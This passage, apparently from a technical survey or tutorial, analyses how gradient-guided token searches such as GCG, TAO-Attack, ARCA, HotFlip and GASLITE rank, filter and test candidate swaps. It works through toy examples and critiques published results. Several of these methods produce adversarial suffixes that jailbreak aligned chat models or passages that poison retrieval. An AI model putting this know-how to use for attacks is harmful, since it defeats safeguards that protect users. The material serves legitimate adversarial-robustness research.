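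A program can avoid this by storing every sequence it has tested and skipping repeats. Looking up a sequence takes almost no time compared with running the model. Li and colleagues keep drawing until they have a full batch of new sequences. When they removed this rule from their method but kept the temperature of 0.1, the final loss rose from 0.268 to 0.563, much worse than ordinary GCG. This is probably because draws concentrated on a few top tokens produce repeats much more often than uniform draws do.

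The program should remove known sequences before cutting the ranking to k tokens. In the example, the search would then test E and C at D instead of E and the original token. It would move to C, with a loss of 0.75, and reach B at the next step. If the program removed known sequences only after the cut, E would be the only candidate left at D.

Testing the same sequence again can be useful if each step measures the loss on a different batch of inputs, because the repeated test provides new information about how well the sequence works on average.

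### When the exact loss is noisy

A forward pass gives a universal trigger's exact loss on each input in the batch, but the batch is only a sample of the inputs the trigger should work on. Random differences between batches can therefore put two candidates in the wrong order.

Suppose one candidate's average loss over all inputs is 0.05 lower than another's, and the difference in loss varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a batch of 32 inputs, the measured average difference has a standard error of 0.5/√32, or 0.088, so the worse candidate would appear better 29 percent of the time. With 512 inputs, this would happen about 1 percent of the time.

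Testing more candidates makes the problem worse. If 100 candidates are all exactly as good as the current token and have independent errors of the same size, the best of them will on average appear to lower the loss by 0.22. A search that accepts any measured improvement would make this swap even though it brings no benefit, so a longer shortlist may need a larger batch of inputs.

Shin and colleagues choose candidates on one batch and compare them on another. After every step, they also measure the new prompt on development data that neither stage uses, and at the end they return the prompt that did best on that data. A bad swap can still mislead the search for a while, but a better prompt from an earlier step isn't lost. They report the final accuracy on a separate test set because the best result on the development data may be partly luck.

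A search should also remeasure the current token's loss on the same batch as the candidates. Otherwise, an easier batch would make every swap look like an improvement. Another way to save computation is to test all candidates on a small batch, then only the best few on a larger one.

### Using a smaller model as a filter

Some of the exact tests can go to a smaller, faster model, called a draft model. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, add this to GCG as an extra filter between the gradient and the model under study, called the target model. For a batch of 512 swaps, each step works as follows:

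1. The draft model computes the loss for all 512 swaps. At the same time, the target model tests 32 of them, chosen at random.
2. The program compares the two models' rankings of those 32 swaps and computes an agreement score α.
3. It keeps the (1 − α) × 512/8 swaps with the lowest draft losses. The better the two models agree, the fewer swaps it keeps.
4. The target model tests these swaps, and the search makes the best swap that the target model has tested in either round.

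With GPT-2 as the draft model for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average agreement was 0.45, so step 3 keeps about 35 swaps. The target model tests about 67 swaps per step instead of 512. The time per step fell from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds.

It is unclear how good an agreement of 0.45 is. The paper's formula is

α = 1 − 3Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a swap's two ranks and m is the number of swaps compared. The usual formula for Spearman's correlation ρ has a 6 in place of the 3, so this α equals (1 + ρ)/2. Two unrelated rankings would score 0.5, and a score of 0.45 would mean that GPT-2 ranked the swaps slightly worse than chance. However, the paper's pseudocode uses Spearman's correlation itself, and on that scale 0.45 is moderate agreement.

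Zhao and colleagues measured success by whether the search achieved its goal, not by the final loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the draft model raised the success rate from 69 to 81 percent, a gain they attribute to the added randomness. Another of their results makes this explanation doubtful. When the random sample in step 1 is as large as the whole batch, the target model tests every swap, so the method should give the same results as ordinary GCG. But it succeeded 87 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for ordinary GCG on the same validation set. Some other difference between the two programs probably accounts for much of the gain.

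Li and colleagues later compared final losses on Llama-2-7B, also with GPT-2 as the draft model. The numbers of target-model tests with a draft model in this table are estimates based on the average agreement of 0.45:

| Search | Target-model tests per step | Final loss | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG, batch of 512 | 512 | 0.247 | 49 min |
| GCG, batch of 64 | 64 | 0.350 | 7 min |
| With draft model, batch of 512 | about 67 | 0.421 | 12 min |
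| With draft model, batch of 64 | about 8 | 0.531 | 3.4 min |

For a batch of 512, filtering swaps with GPT-2 as a draft model made the search four times as fast but raised the final loss from 0.247 to 0.421. Ordinary GCG with 64 tests per step reached a lower loss than the filtered search in less time, with about the same number of target-model tests, so testing fewer swaps worked better here than filtering them. The two searches may also have used different shortlist lengths, because Li and colleagues set k to half the batch size.

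A draft model may work better when it is closely related to the target model. Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to AutoPrompt, with RoBERTa-base as the draft model for the larger RoBERTa-large. This made the search about 1.8 times as fast, while accuracy fell only from 91.4 to 90.6 percent on film reviews and from 69.3 to 68.9 percent on sentence pairs. They did not compare this with an AutoPrompt search that tests fewer candidates in the same time, so their results don't show whether the draft model is worth using.

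## Searching over several swaps with a beam

A prompt or universal trigger usually needs several swaps, and the best pair of swaps may not contain the best single swap. Testing every pair isn't practical, because with 20 editable positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 195 billion ways to change two positions. Testing them all would take 87 years at 256,000 tests an hour.

Beam search tests only a small part of these combinations. At each step, it extends every partial solution it has kept by one swap, then keeps the b best results, where b is the beam width. A search with b = 1 is greedy, because it commits to one swap before looking for the next.

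### A pair that greedy search misses

Suppose an input has two positions that both hold token O, and tokens S and T are the only possible replacements. The embeddings are single numbers: 0 for O, 1 for S and 2 for T. With x for the embedding at position 1 and y for the one at position 2, the loss is

L(x, y) = 4(x + y − 2)² + (x − y)²

The current loss is 16. A greedy search goes from left to right and computes the exact loss for each swap. At position 1, S lowers the loss to 5 and T lowers it to 4, so the search keeps T. At position 2, S would then raise the loss to 5 and T would raise it to 16, so the search leaves O in place and ends with a loss of 4. Another pass wouldn't help, because no single swap from there lowers the loss, even though S at both positions would give a loss of 0.

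A beam of two keeps both S and T at position 1. It then tests all four pairs and finds the best one, using six exact tests instead of four. GCG could also escape the greedy result, since it moves to the best tested swap even when the loss rises. Its loss would go from 4 to 5 and then to 0.

The same example shows how a gradient becomes stale. At the start, the gradient at position 2 is −16, so T scores −32 there. Once T is at position 1, the gradient at position 2 is −4 and T scores −8. Swapping T into position 2 would then raise the loss by 12, so the new score is closer to the actual change but still has the wrong sign. Recomputing the gradient accounts for the earlier swap but not for the curvature along the next one.

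### Ranking partial solutions by gradient scores

HotFlip's beam search adds up the gradient scores of the swaps made so far. For three swaps c₁, c₂ and c₃, Ebrahimi and colleagues define the total as

score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = s(c₁ | x₀) + s(c₂ | x₁) + s(c₃ | x₂)

Here x₀ is the original text, x₁ is the text after the first swap, x₂ is the text after the second, and s(c | x) is the gradient score of swap c computed at text x. The search computes a new gradient for each partial solution after every swap, but any error in an earlier score stays in the total.

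Computing a new gradient includes a forward pass, which gives the exact loss of the partial solution without extra computation. In their later work on translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues ranked each extension by this loss plus the gradient score of the next change, and found that this worked better than summing the scores. The table applies both rankings to the two-position example, with lower predictions ranked higher.

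| Tokens at positions 1 and 2 | True loss | Predicted from summed scores | Predicted from exact loss after first swap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S, S | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| S, T | 5 | −20 | −15 |
| T, S | 5 | −20 | 0 |
| T, T | 16 | −24 | −4 |

For S at both positions, the scores are −16 and −10, so adding both to the starting loss of 16 predicts a loss of 16 − 16 − 10 = −10. Adding only the second score to the exact loss of 5 after the first swap predicts 5 − 10 = −5.

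The summed scores rank the best pair last. They rank the pair with T at both positions first, although its loss is the same as the original input's. Using the exact loss after the first swap moves the best pair to second place. A beam of two would therefore keep it, and running the model on both pairs would then show that it is better.

### Ranking partial solutions by exact loss

Wallace and colleagues use gradient scores only to propose tokens. Their search goes through the trigger from left to right. At each position, it extends every partial solution with the k best-scored tokens, runs the model on all the results, and keeps the b sequences with the lowest loss on the current batch. In the example, this means ranking by the true-loss column, which puts the best pair first.

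Computing exact losses corrects the estimate's errors for every token the search tests, which summed scores can't do. But as Wallace and colleagues describe it, the search uses the gradient at the current trigger to choose candidates for every position, so the shortlists for later positions don't reflect swaps made earlier in the pass.

The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. In this table, r is the number of swaps, L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the vocabulary or alphabet.

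| Ranking | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summed gradient scores | about br | about br |
| Exact loss of k candidates per partial solution | about bkr | 1 with a shared gradient |
| Exact loss of every possible swap | about brL\|V\| | 0 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues write the computation required for the first and last rows as O(br) and O(brL|V|), which describes how it grows and ignores constant factors. For a 200-character text, an alphabet of 70 characters, 20 flips and a beam of ten, searching with summed scores takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Testing 20 candidates per partial solution takes about 4,000 forward passes, and testing every flip takes 2.8 million.

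### The news classification experiment

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the summed-score beam on a character-level classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. They used a tenth of the 7,600 test articles and a beam of ten, and changed at most 10 percent of the characters in each article. They allowed a change only if it produced a word outside the classifier's vocabulary, which made the change less likely to alter the meaning.

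A search succeeded only if the classifier gave a wrong answer with at least a chosen confidence. Beam search succeeded on more than 90 percent of the articles even when the required confidence was 0.9. Greedy search was less effective, especially when the required confidence was high. A search that tried random character changes, without gradients, did much worse than beam search.

This success is compatible with the failure in the two-position example. The search only had to find one set of changes that made the classifier confidently wrong, and many sets may have done so. At a confidence of 0.5, it changed only 4.18 percent of the characters on average, less than half its budget. Ranking errors matter more to someone who needs the lowest possible loss. The beam of ten used about ten times as many model runs per swap as greedy search, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better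 for the same amount of computation.

### When a wider beam helps

Wallace and colleagues found that beam search improved the success rate little or not at all for classification, but helped considerably for reading comprehension. They tested reading comprehension on questions beginning with "who", using triggers that made the model choose a fixed answer, and varied the beam width with only five gradient candidates per position.

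Their main experiments follow the same pattern. They used a beam of five for reading comprehension and a beam of one for word-level sentiment and for judging sentence pairs. The exception among the classifiers was a character-level search on a sentiment model, which used a beam of three. Its trigger was a single four-character word, and the effects of those characters probably depend heavily on one another.

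Interactions between tokens could explain the difference between the tasks. The triggers for sentence pairs had only one word, so there was no combination to find. On sentiment, a single word cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86 to 46 percent, and three words cut it to 29 percent. Each word may push the prediction in the same direction largely on its own, and greedy search works well in that case.

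In reading comprehension, the words around the fixed answer have to make it look like the answer to the question. Removing any one token lowered the success rate on the model used for the search. Wallace and colleagues also shuffled the words before and after the answer ten times, with these success rates in percent:

| Word order | "Why" questions | "Who" questions | "When" questions | "Where" questions |
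|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As optimized | 31.6 | 34.4 | 39.4 | 42.9 |
| Shuffled, average of ten | 1.7 | 27.8 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| Shuffled, best of ten | 6.5 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 40.8 |

Word order matters, so a token's effect depends on its neighbors. But the beam-width test used "who" questions, where shuffling the words did relatively little harm. Interactions between tokens may therefore be only part of the explanation.

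The gain from a larger beam could also come partly from running more exact tests. With five candidates, a beam of one tests five sequences per position and a beam of five tests 25. Testing more candidates greatly improved the sentiment triggers even with a beam of one, so a longer shortlist might have produced some of the same gain here. A fair comparison of beam sizes would use the same total number of forward passes for each.

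### Making several swaps from one gradient

A search can use one gradient to choose several swaps instead of recomputing it after each swap. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this when they trained the news classifier on altered texts. They flipped 20 percent of the characters in each training text, using a single backward pass to choose the flips with the highest scores. For a 200-character text, this takes one backward pass instead of 40.

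| Training | Error on unaltered text | Success rate of the search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With flips from one gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on the flips made the classifier more robust than either alternative did, but the beam search used in the test still succeeded on most texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the beam's success mainly to its finding stronger combinations than the single-gradient method used in training.

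Choosing all the swaps from one gradient ignores how they interact. In the two-position example, the first gradient gives T a score of −32 at each position, so the predicted loss for using it at both is −48. The true loss is 16, the same as at the start of the search.

In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues checked such estimates on German sentences by making the best-scored flip in every word at once and comparing the sum of the scores with the true increase in loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, measured across different sentences rather than across different sets of flips for the same sentence. Sentence length may account for some of the correlation, because longer sentences have more flips and more output words, so both totals tend to grow with length. The method was fast enough that adversarial training took only three times as long as ordinary training.

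Exact tests make it safer to reuse a gradient. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested the robustness of document search with a method called GASLITE, which optimizes a passage to match a set of queries. With their usual settings, each round works as follows:

1. Compute gradients for 50 randomly altered copies of a 100-token sequence and average them.
2. Choose 20 positions at random.
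3. At the first of these positions, run the model on the 128 best-scored replacements and keep the best, or keep the current token if none is better.
4. Move to the next position and repeat, using the changed sequence but the old gradient.

The exact test includes all earlier swaps, so a stale score can't make the search accept a harmful swap, but it can still keep a useful token off the shortlist.

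How much time reusing the gradient saves depends on how long the gradient takes compared with the exact tests. Suppose a gradient takes as long as three forward passes. One GASLITE round then takes the equivalent of 150 forward passes for the gradients and up to 2,560 for the tests. Computing a new averaged gradient for each of the 20 positions would raise the 150 to 3,000 and roughly double the total. GCG computes only one gradient for 512 tests, so reusing it would save less than 1 percent.

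Ben-Tov and Sharif compared changing 20 positions per gradient with changing one, in five runs on one retriever and one topic. With 20 positions, the passage reached the top ten results for 84.6 percent of the queries used in the search, compared with 80.7 percent with one. The difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real, but it comes from a single setting. Changing more than 20 positions per gradient improved the result further but took longer, because the search has to finish each position before it can start the next.

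### Dividing a fixed number of tests

For one left-to-right pass over n positions, an exact-loss beam takes

k + (n − 1)bk

tests if b is no larger than k, because there is only one partial solution at the first position. With eight editable positions, a beam of five and 20 candidates, this comes to 20 + 7 × 100 = 720. The same number of tests would also pay for a beam of two with 48 candidates, or a greedy search with 90.

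A longer shortlist helps more when good tokens often have poor gradient scores, while a wider beam helps more when swaps interact strongly. By the earlier estimate, cutting a shortlist from 256 to 64 tokens lowers recall from 35 to 18 percent. A beam of four with 64 candidates is therefore worthwhile only if it gains more from better combinations than it loses by missing good tokens.

To measure interactions, we can take 20 swaps that each lower the loss, all at different positions, and group them into ten pairs. Testing the single swaps and the ten pairs takes only 30 forward passes for one input. If each pair's true loss change is close to the sum of its two separate changes, a greedy search with a long shortlist is a sensible choice. If the sums are often far off, as in the two-position example, where using T twice gives a sum of −24 but a true change of 0, some of the tests should go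 to a wider beam.

Direct evidence on how to divide the tests is scarce. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) reports that widening the beam improved results more than adding candidates to each partial solution. Adding candidates increases the options at one step, while a wider beam also carries more of them forward. The study built images token by token and didn't use gradient scores, so it supports the general reasoning more than any particular setting.

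GASLITE did best with a shortlist of between 100 and 200 tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that longer lists did worse because the extra candidates were lower quality. But the search keeps the best token it tests, so extra candidates can't make any single step worse. If the decline isn't random variation, it may come from swaps that look best at one step but lead to worse combinations later.

A wide beam also helps little if it fills with near-copies. Suppose the search in the two-position example could start at either position. T at position 1 and T at position 2 both give a loss of 4, so they would fill a beam of two and push out both partial solutions that contain S. If each further swap has to change a new position, the search misses the best pair, which a beam of three would find.

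In prompt searches on Gemma 2 2B, Cardoso and colleagues found that selecting the best prompts from the whole pool quickly led to minor variations of one prompt. Their method, ADAPT, keeps ten prompts in three groups and reserves places for the best prompts of each group. It outperformed GCG on 70 percent of 486 features, but the two methods also start their searches and propose swaps differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the groups helped.

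Separate greedy runs are a simpler way to keep the search varied. In Cardoso and colleagues' tests of GCG on 50 mostly difficult features, the typical gap between the best and worst runs from the same starting prompt was 20 percent of the highest activation found in a text dataset. In the eight-position example, five greedy runs with 18 candidates each take 720 tests, the same number as a beam of five with 20 candidates, so the two methods can be compared fairly.

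## Correcting the score before ranking

Exact tests and wider beams help only with tokens that reach the shortlist. A search can get better tokens onto the shortlist by changing how it scores them. Most of the evidence for such changes comes from the results of complete searches, which also depend on how each search samples and tests candidates. A lower final loss therefore doesn't prove that the new scores rank tokens more accurately.

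### Penalizing long steps

Because the missing curvature term grows with the square of the step length, distance can serve as a rough substitute for it. In *Faster-GCG*, Li and colleagues add a penalty that is proportional to distance:

penalized score = g · δ + λ‖δ‖

Here δ is the change in embedding, and a larger λ penalizes distant tokens more. The table applies λ = 3 to the five-candidate example and also shows the result of adding the squared step length instead.

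| Token | Step length | Gradient score | Score with λ = 3 | Score plus squared length | True loss change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | −6 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| D | 2.06 | −4 | +2.18 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| B | 1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1.12 | −1 | +2.35 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| E | 1 | +2 | +5 | +3 | +3 |

With λ = 3, B moves from third place to first, and the rank correlation with the true order rises from −0.10 to 0.87. Any λ above 2 puts B first, while a smaller λ leaves A first. If λ is above about 25, distance outweighs the gradient so much that E, one of the two worst tokens, comes second.

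The penalized scores are all positive, even though B and C lower the loss, so the scores no longer estimate the loss change. The current token has a penalized score of zero and would rank first here, so the program has to exclude it.

Adding the squared length fits this example better because the true error also grows with the square of the distance. Here the squared length also equals the error bound M‖δ‖²/2, so adding it to the score gives the worst loss change the bound allows. The result is exact for A, B and E, but slightly too high for C and D because their steps go partly in the y direction, where the curvature is lower.

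A penalty proportional to plain distance can favor steps that are too short. If θ is the angle between the step and the direction of steepest descent, the penalized score equals

‖δ‖ (λ − ‖g‖ cos θ)

Among tokens in the same direction, this formula always ranks either the nearest or the farthest first. Suppose the example had a sixth token at (0.1, 0). With λ = 3, it would score +0.1 and outrank B, even though it lowers the loss by only 0.19. With the squared length, it would score −0.19, the exact change in loss, and B would stay first.

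The formula also shows that λ has to suit the gradient's length, ‖g‖, which differs between models and changes during a search. If λ exceeds ‖g‖, every swap gets a positive score and short steps have an advantage.

Li and colleagues tested four values of λ on Llama-2-7B, with 64 exact tests per step and a sampling temperature of 0.1:

| λ | Final loss |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.347 |
| 3 | 0.317 |
| 10 | 0.268 |
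| 30 | 0.307 |

The advantage of λ = 10 is much larger than the variation between runs, which they estimate at about 0.006. They then used the same value on four other models. The complete method, which also changes the sampling and avoids repeated tests, reached a loss 8 to 23 percent lower than GCG's on all five models.

They also compared the predicted and true order of the top 64 tokens in their one-token searches. With λ = 10, the correlation rose from 0.044 to 0.285. A random order would reach 0.285 only about 1 percent of the time, even if the ten shortlists in this test were copies of one another. The correlation is still weak, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in the true ranks. Tokens on a shortlist all have similar gradient scores, so much of the improvement may come from distance alone. Ranking the same tokens by distance without the gradient would test this.

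The paper is inconsistent about which tokens get the penalty. Its pseudocode picks the k tokens with the best plain scores and adds the penalty only to those, so distant tokens can still keep closer ones off the shortlist. In the example with k = 2, the shortlist would contain A and D, and no value of λ could add B.

One result doesn't fit this procedure. When the search sampled uniformly from the shortlist, the penalty and a rule against repeated tests together lowered the final loss from 0.350 to 0.309. Reordering the shortlist should make no difference to uniform sampling, and avoiding repeats probably explains little of the gain, because they made up only about 6 percent of GCG's tests. The experiments may have applied the penalty to the whole vocabulary before choosing the shortlist. That version is also more useful, because it can bring in tokens that the plain score leaves out.

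Penalizing the whole vocabulary takes little extra computation. The squared distance between two embeddings is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. A program can compute the lengths once and get the dot products from one more matrix product. If each step changes one token, only that position's distances need updating.

The benefit nearly disappears when a search runs many exact tests per step. With 512 tests per step, the complete method reached a loss of 0.244, compared with 0.247 for GCG. With 64 tests it reached 0.268, so its main advantage was getting close to GCG's result with an eighth of the tests.

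### Averaging gradients from several tokens

In their search method, ARCA, Jones and colleagues put several random tokens in the position, one at a time, and compute a gradient for each. They average the resulting estimates instead of using only the gradient at the current token. They suggest that this reduces random variation and describes the loss better across the whole vocabulary.

Let c₁ to c_m be the embeddings of the random tokens, and let g_j be the gradient when token j is in place. The first-order estimate from token j for a candidate with embedding e′ is

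L(e′) ≈ L(c_j) + g_j · (e′ − c_j)

Averaging all m estimates gives

L(e′) ≈ ḡ · e′ + (1/m) Σ [L(c_j) − g_j · c_j]

where ḡ is the average gradient. The sum doesn't contain e′, so it adds the same amount to every candidate and can't affect their order. The program therefore needs only the average gradient and one product with the embedding matrix.

The averaged score is still linear, so it can't represent a loss that falls and then rises again. In the five-candidate example, the gradient is (4, 0) at A, (0, 0) at B, (−1, 1) at C, (2, 0.5) at D and (−4, 0) at E. Their average is (0.2, 0.3), which gives these scores:

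| Token | Averaged score | Predicted rank | True rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| E | −0.20 | 1 | 4= |
| B | +0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| C | +0.40 | 3 | 2 |
| D | +0.55 | 4 | 3 |
| A | +0.60 | 5 | 4= |

E ranks first although it is tied for worst. The other four are in the right order, and a search would find B by testing two tokens instead of three. But B is halfway between A and E, so no linear score can put it alone in first place, no matter how many gradients we average.

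For a quadratic loss, the average gradient equals the gradient at the average of the sampled embeddings, which here is (1.1, 0.3). Averaging therefore moves the starting point of the estimate from the current token toward the middle of the vocabulary, which can shorten the steps. For orthogonal embeddings of equal length, starting from an average close to zero roughly halves the squared distance, and with it the typical second-order error.

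Jones and colleagues tested ARCA by searching for prompts that GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J would complete with the name of a given US senator. When the target is fixed, ARCA's scores differ from AutoPrompt's only in the averaging. The table shows the percentage of the time each method found a prompt, averaged over prompt lengths.

| Model and permitted tokens | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, any tokens | 72 | 58 |
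| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55 | 30 |
| GPT-J, any tokens | 58 | 50 |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41 | 26 |

ARCA did better in all four settings, but it also used more computation per step. Both methods ran exact tests on 32 candidates, and ARCA also averaged 32 gradients where AutoPrompt used one. If a gradient takes as long as three forward passes, an ARCA step takes as long as 128 forward passes and an AutoPrompt step as long as 35. AutoPrompt could have tested about 125 candidates in the time of one ARCA step. In practice the difference is smaller, because a graphics processor can compute the 32 gradients in one batch. Jones and colleagues report that ARCA finished much faster overall.

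Some of the gain may also come from testing a wider variety of tokens, which could help even if the ranking were no more accurate. ARCA draws new random tokens whenever it returns to a position, so its shortlist changes even if the rest of the prompt doesn't.

GASLITE, the passage search by Ben-Tov and Sharif, also averages gradients, but this addresses a different error. It uses 50 altered copies of the passage, each with one token changed at a random position. With 100 positions, there is a 60 percent chance that no copy changes a given position, so most of the gradients there are computed with the current token in place and a different token elsewhere. The average therefore accounts for changes in the context around a position, but not for how the loss behaves far from the current embedding. This suits GASLITE, which changes up to 20 positions before it computes a new gradient.

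Ben-Tov and Sharif compared versions with and without averaging in five runs on one retriever and one topic. The objective, which can be at most 1, was the cosine similarity between the passage and the average of the query vectors. It reached 0.975 with averaging and 0.966 without, a difference of about five standard errors. Averaging helped more than either changing several positions per gradient or discarding token sequences that would change when converted to text and back.

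Under the same assumption about the time for a gradient, the extra 49 gradients add about 6 percent to the time for a full GASLITE round. Averaging over a few copies gave much of the benefit, so a search with fewer exact tests per gradient could use fewer than 50 copies.

### Computing part of the score exactly

The gradient sometimes leaves out part of a swap's effect. ARCA can search for a prompt and its output together, for example a French prompt that the model continues in English, so it swaps tokens in the output as well as the prompt. A new output token affects the loss through its own probability given the preceding text and through the probabilities of the tokens after it. The gradient with respect to its input embedding includes only the effect on later tokens. No tokens follow the last output token, so the gradient of the output's log-probability is zero there and every candidate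 gets the same score.

Jones and colleagues correct this by splitting the log-probability of the output. If v is the new token at position i, then

log P(output) = log P(output up to and including v) + log P(tokens after v, given v)

One forward pass gives the exact value of the first term for every v, because a language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary. Only the other term needs the averaged gradient. In searches for French or German prompts with English continuations, ARCA found some examples and AutoPrompt found none. This correction isn't needed when the search changes only the prompt.

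### Choosing the direction before the size

To stop long steps from outranking better-aligned ones, Xu and colleagues treat direction and size separately in *TAO-Attack*. For every token, their method first computes the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of steepest descent:

cos θ = −g · δ / (‖g‖ ‖δ‖)

It keeps the k tokens with the highest cosines, then samples from them with a probability that rises exponentially with −g · δ, the predicted reduction in loss. Ranking by cosine is the same as ranking by gradient score divided by step length, so the first stage compares the predicted change in loss per unit of distance. This takes about as much extra computation as applying a distance penalty to the whole vocabulary.

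In the five-candidate example, A and B have a cosine of 1, D has 0.97, C has 0.45 and E has −1. With k = 2, the filter keeps A and B, whereas the plain score would keep A and D, so the filter puts the best token, B, on the shortlist. But the second stage samples by predicted reduction, which is 6 for A and only 2 for B. At the temperature of 0.5 that Xu and colleagues use, the search would draw A more than 99.9 percent of the time. Testing both tokens exactly would find B.

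If the loss were linear, the dot product would give the exact change in loss, which is the slope in the chosen direction times the distance. Mixing direction and size is therefore not an error in itself. For example, with a constant gradient of (−2, 0), two candidates displaced from the current token by (3, 1) and (0.5, 0) change the loss by −6 and −1. Their cosines with the negative gradient are 0.95 and 1, so a direction filter with k = 1 would keep the second token even though the first lowers the loss more.

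Direction matters because of curvature. For the same predicted reduction, a better-aligned step is shorter, and a shorter step has a smaller error bound. Xu and colleagues' own analysis starts from the bound M‖δ‖²/2. Let S be the predicted reduction. For a single candidate, their argument guarantees that the loss falls by at least

S − M S² / (2‖g‖² cos² θ)

In the example, the lower bound is 2 − 1 = 1 for B and 6 − 9 = −3 for A, both equal to the true reductions. The bound weakens and then becomes negative as S grows, yet the second stage favors tokens with a large S. The same analysis would support ranking the filtered tokens by this bound instead, which amounts to adding a squared distance penalty.

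A direction filter may also do less in a large model than the example suggests, because few tokens line up with the gradient. If 32,000 steps pointed in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the 256th-best cosine would be about 0.04, an angle of about 88 degrees. Even the tokens that passed the filter would then move almost perpendicular to the gradient. Real embeddings are not random, so the actual angles may be better, and they are easy to record.

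The evidence for this ranking rule comes from complete searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Replacing only GCG's ranking and sampling with the new rule reduced the average number of steps from 702 to 620. GCG with plain scores and the same kind of exponential sampling took 687 steps, so most of the gain came from the direction filter. In a modified version of GCG, the new rule reduced the average from 582 to 496. Over the first 500 steps, the loss also fell faster with the direction filter than with exponential sampling alone. That comparison covers only the inputs on which both methods succeeded, so it may not hold for harder ones.

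Li and colleagues later compared the final losses of the complete methods under the same limits, with 64 tests per step and 500 steps:

| Model | GCG | TAO-Attack | Faster-GCG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.350 | 0.278 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.863 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.485 | 0.440 | 0.445 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.672 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.312 | 0.296 | 0.251 |

TAO-Attack beat GCG on four of the five models, and Faster-GCG beat it on all five. The table doesn't isolate the effects of the direction filter and the distance penalty, because both methods include other changes. TAO-Attack also adds terms to the loss during its search, so it doesn't optimize only for the loss in the table.

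### Reducing gradients inside the model

*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples*, by a different group of Li and colleagues, changes the backward pass itself. A transformer consists of blocks that add something to their input. In each one, a skip connection carries the input forward unchanged, and a module, either an attention layer or a small feed-forward network, computes a value to add to it:

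output = input + module(input)

The gradient at the input is therefore the sum of the gradients through the skip connection and the module. The method multiplies the module's part by 0.5 in every block and leaves the skip connection's part unchanged. This takes almost no extra computation. The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers, where researchers compute a gradient on one model and use it on another whose gradients they can't access. Li and colleagues see the gap between a gradient and the effect of a token swap as a similar problem.

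They first compared the directions of the module's gradient and the skip connection's gradient during GCG searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Averaged over 100 examples, the cosine between them was negative in most blocks, so the module's gradient partly canceled the skip connection's. To see which branch affected the loss more, they replaced a random token in an optimized prompt and recorded the value each branch produced. They then ran the original prompt with only one branch's value replaced by the recorded one, and measured the change in loss. Replacing the skip connection's value changed the loss much more than replacing the module's.

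Neither result shows that the module's gradient is inaccurate. Two real effects can oppose each other, and the correct gradient includes both. The intervention also compares unequal quantities. The skip connection carries the token's embedding plus everything that earlier modules have added, while a module adds only one term, so the skip connection would usually have the larger effect even if both gradients were accurate.

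Halving the module's part can still improve the estimate for a long step, because skip connections are linear and most of the curvature is in the modules. Suppose the skip connection lowers the loss by 1 per unit of distance, and the module raises it by 1.5 per unit at first but levels off at a total of 0.5. For a step of length 2, the ordinary score is 2 × (−1 + 1.5) = +1, but the true change is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. Halving the module's gradient gives 2 × (−1 + 0.75) = −0.5, which has the right sign. If the module's effect did not level off, however, the true change would be +1 and the halved score would have the wrong sign.

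The factor also applies once for each module a route passes through. Llama-2-7B has 64 modules in its 32 layers, and the gradient adds up every route through them. Halving multiplies a route through one module by 0.5 and a route through four by 0.0625, so the method gives relatively more weight to short routes. It can't remove the modules' gradients completely, because skip connections don't carry information between positions, so an edited token can affect a later prediction only through at least one attention module.

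With the gradients halved, GCG reached a lower loss on 100 target texts, and the share of searches after which the model produced exactly the target text rose from 54 to 72 percent. When the researchers reduced the skip connections' gradients instead, the share fell to zero. This control is less informative than it looks, because if each skip connection's gradient is halved, the contribution of a route through only one of the 64 modules shrinks by a factor of 2⁶³, and routes through many modules dominate the total.

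The gain shows that the altered gradient led this search to better swaps, but the experiment didn't compare predicted and true ranks. Computing both gradients at the same inputs and measuring their recall at k against the same exact losses would show whether the ranking improved. Those losses can also be used to compare factors other than 0.5 and 1.

### Predicting the gradient without a backward pass

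A less exact gradient may be acceptable if it takes much less time. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replace the backward pass with a linear formula:

predicted gradient = A h + b

Here h is a vector of the model's activations at a middle layer. The researchers fit the matrix A and vector b by linear regression on examples with known gradients. At test time, the program runs the model only up to that layer and applies the formula. The predictor works for one model, layer, objective and type of prompt, so a new task requires new training.

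If the activity and the gradient follow a joint normal distribution with the same averages and covariances for every input, the linear formula gives the best prediction from h. The researchers show that a very wide, idealized network meets these conditions. When the conditions don't hold, the formula is still the best linear prediction, but a nonlinear one might do better. Even a perfect predictor would only reproduce the ordinary gradient, so the errors from curvature and long steps would remain.

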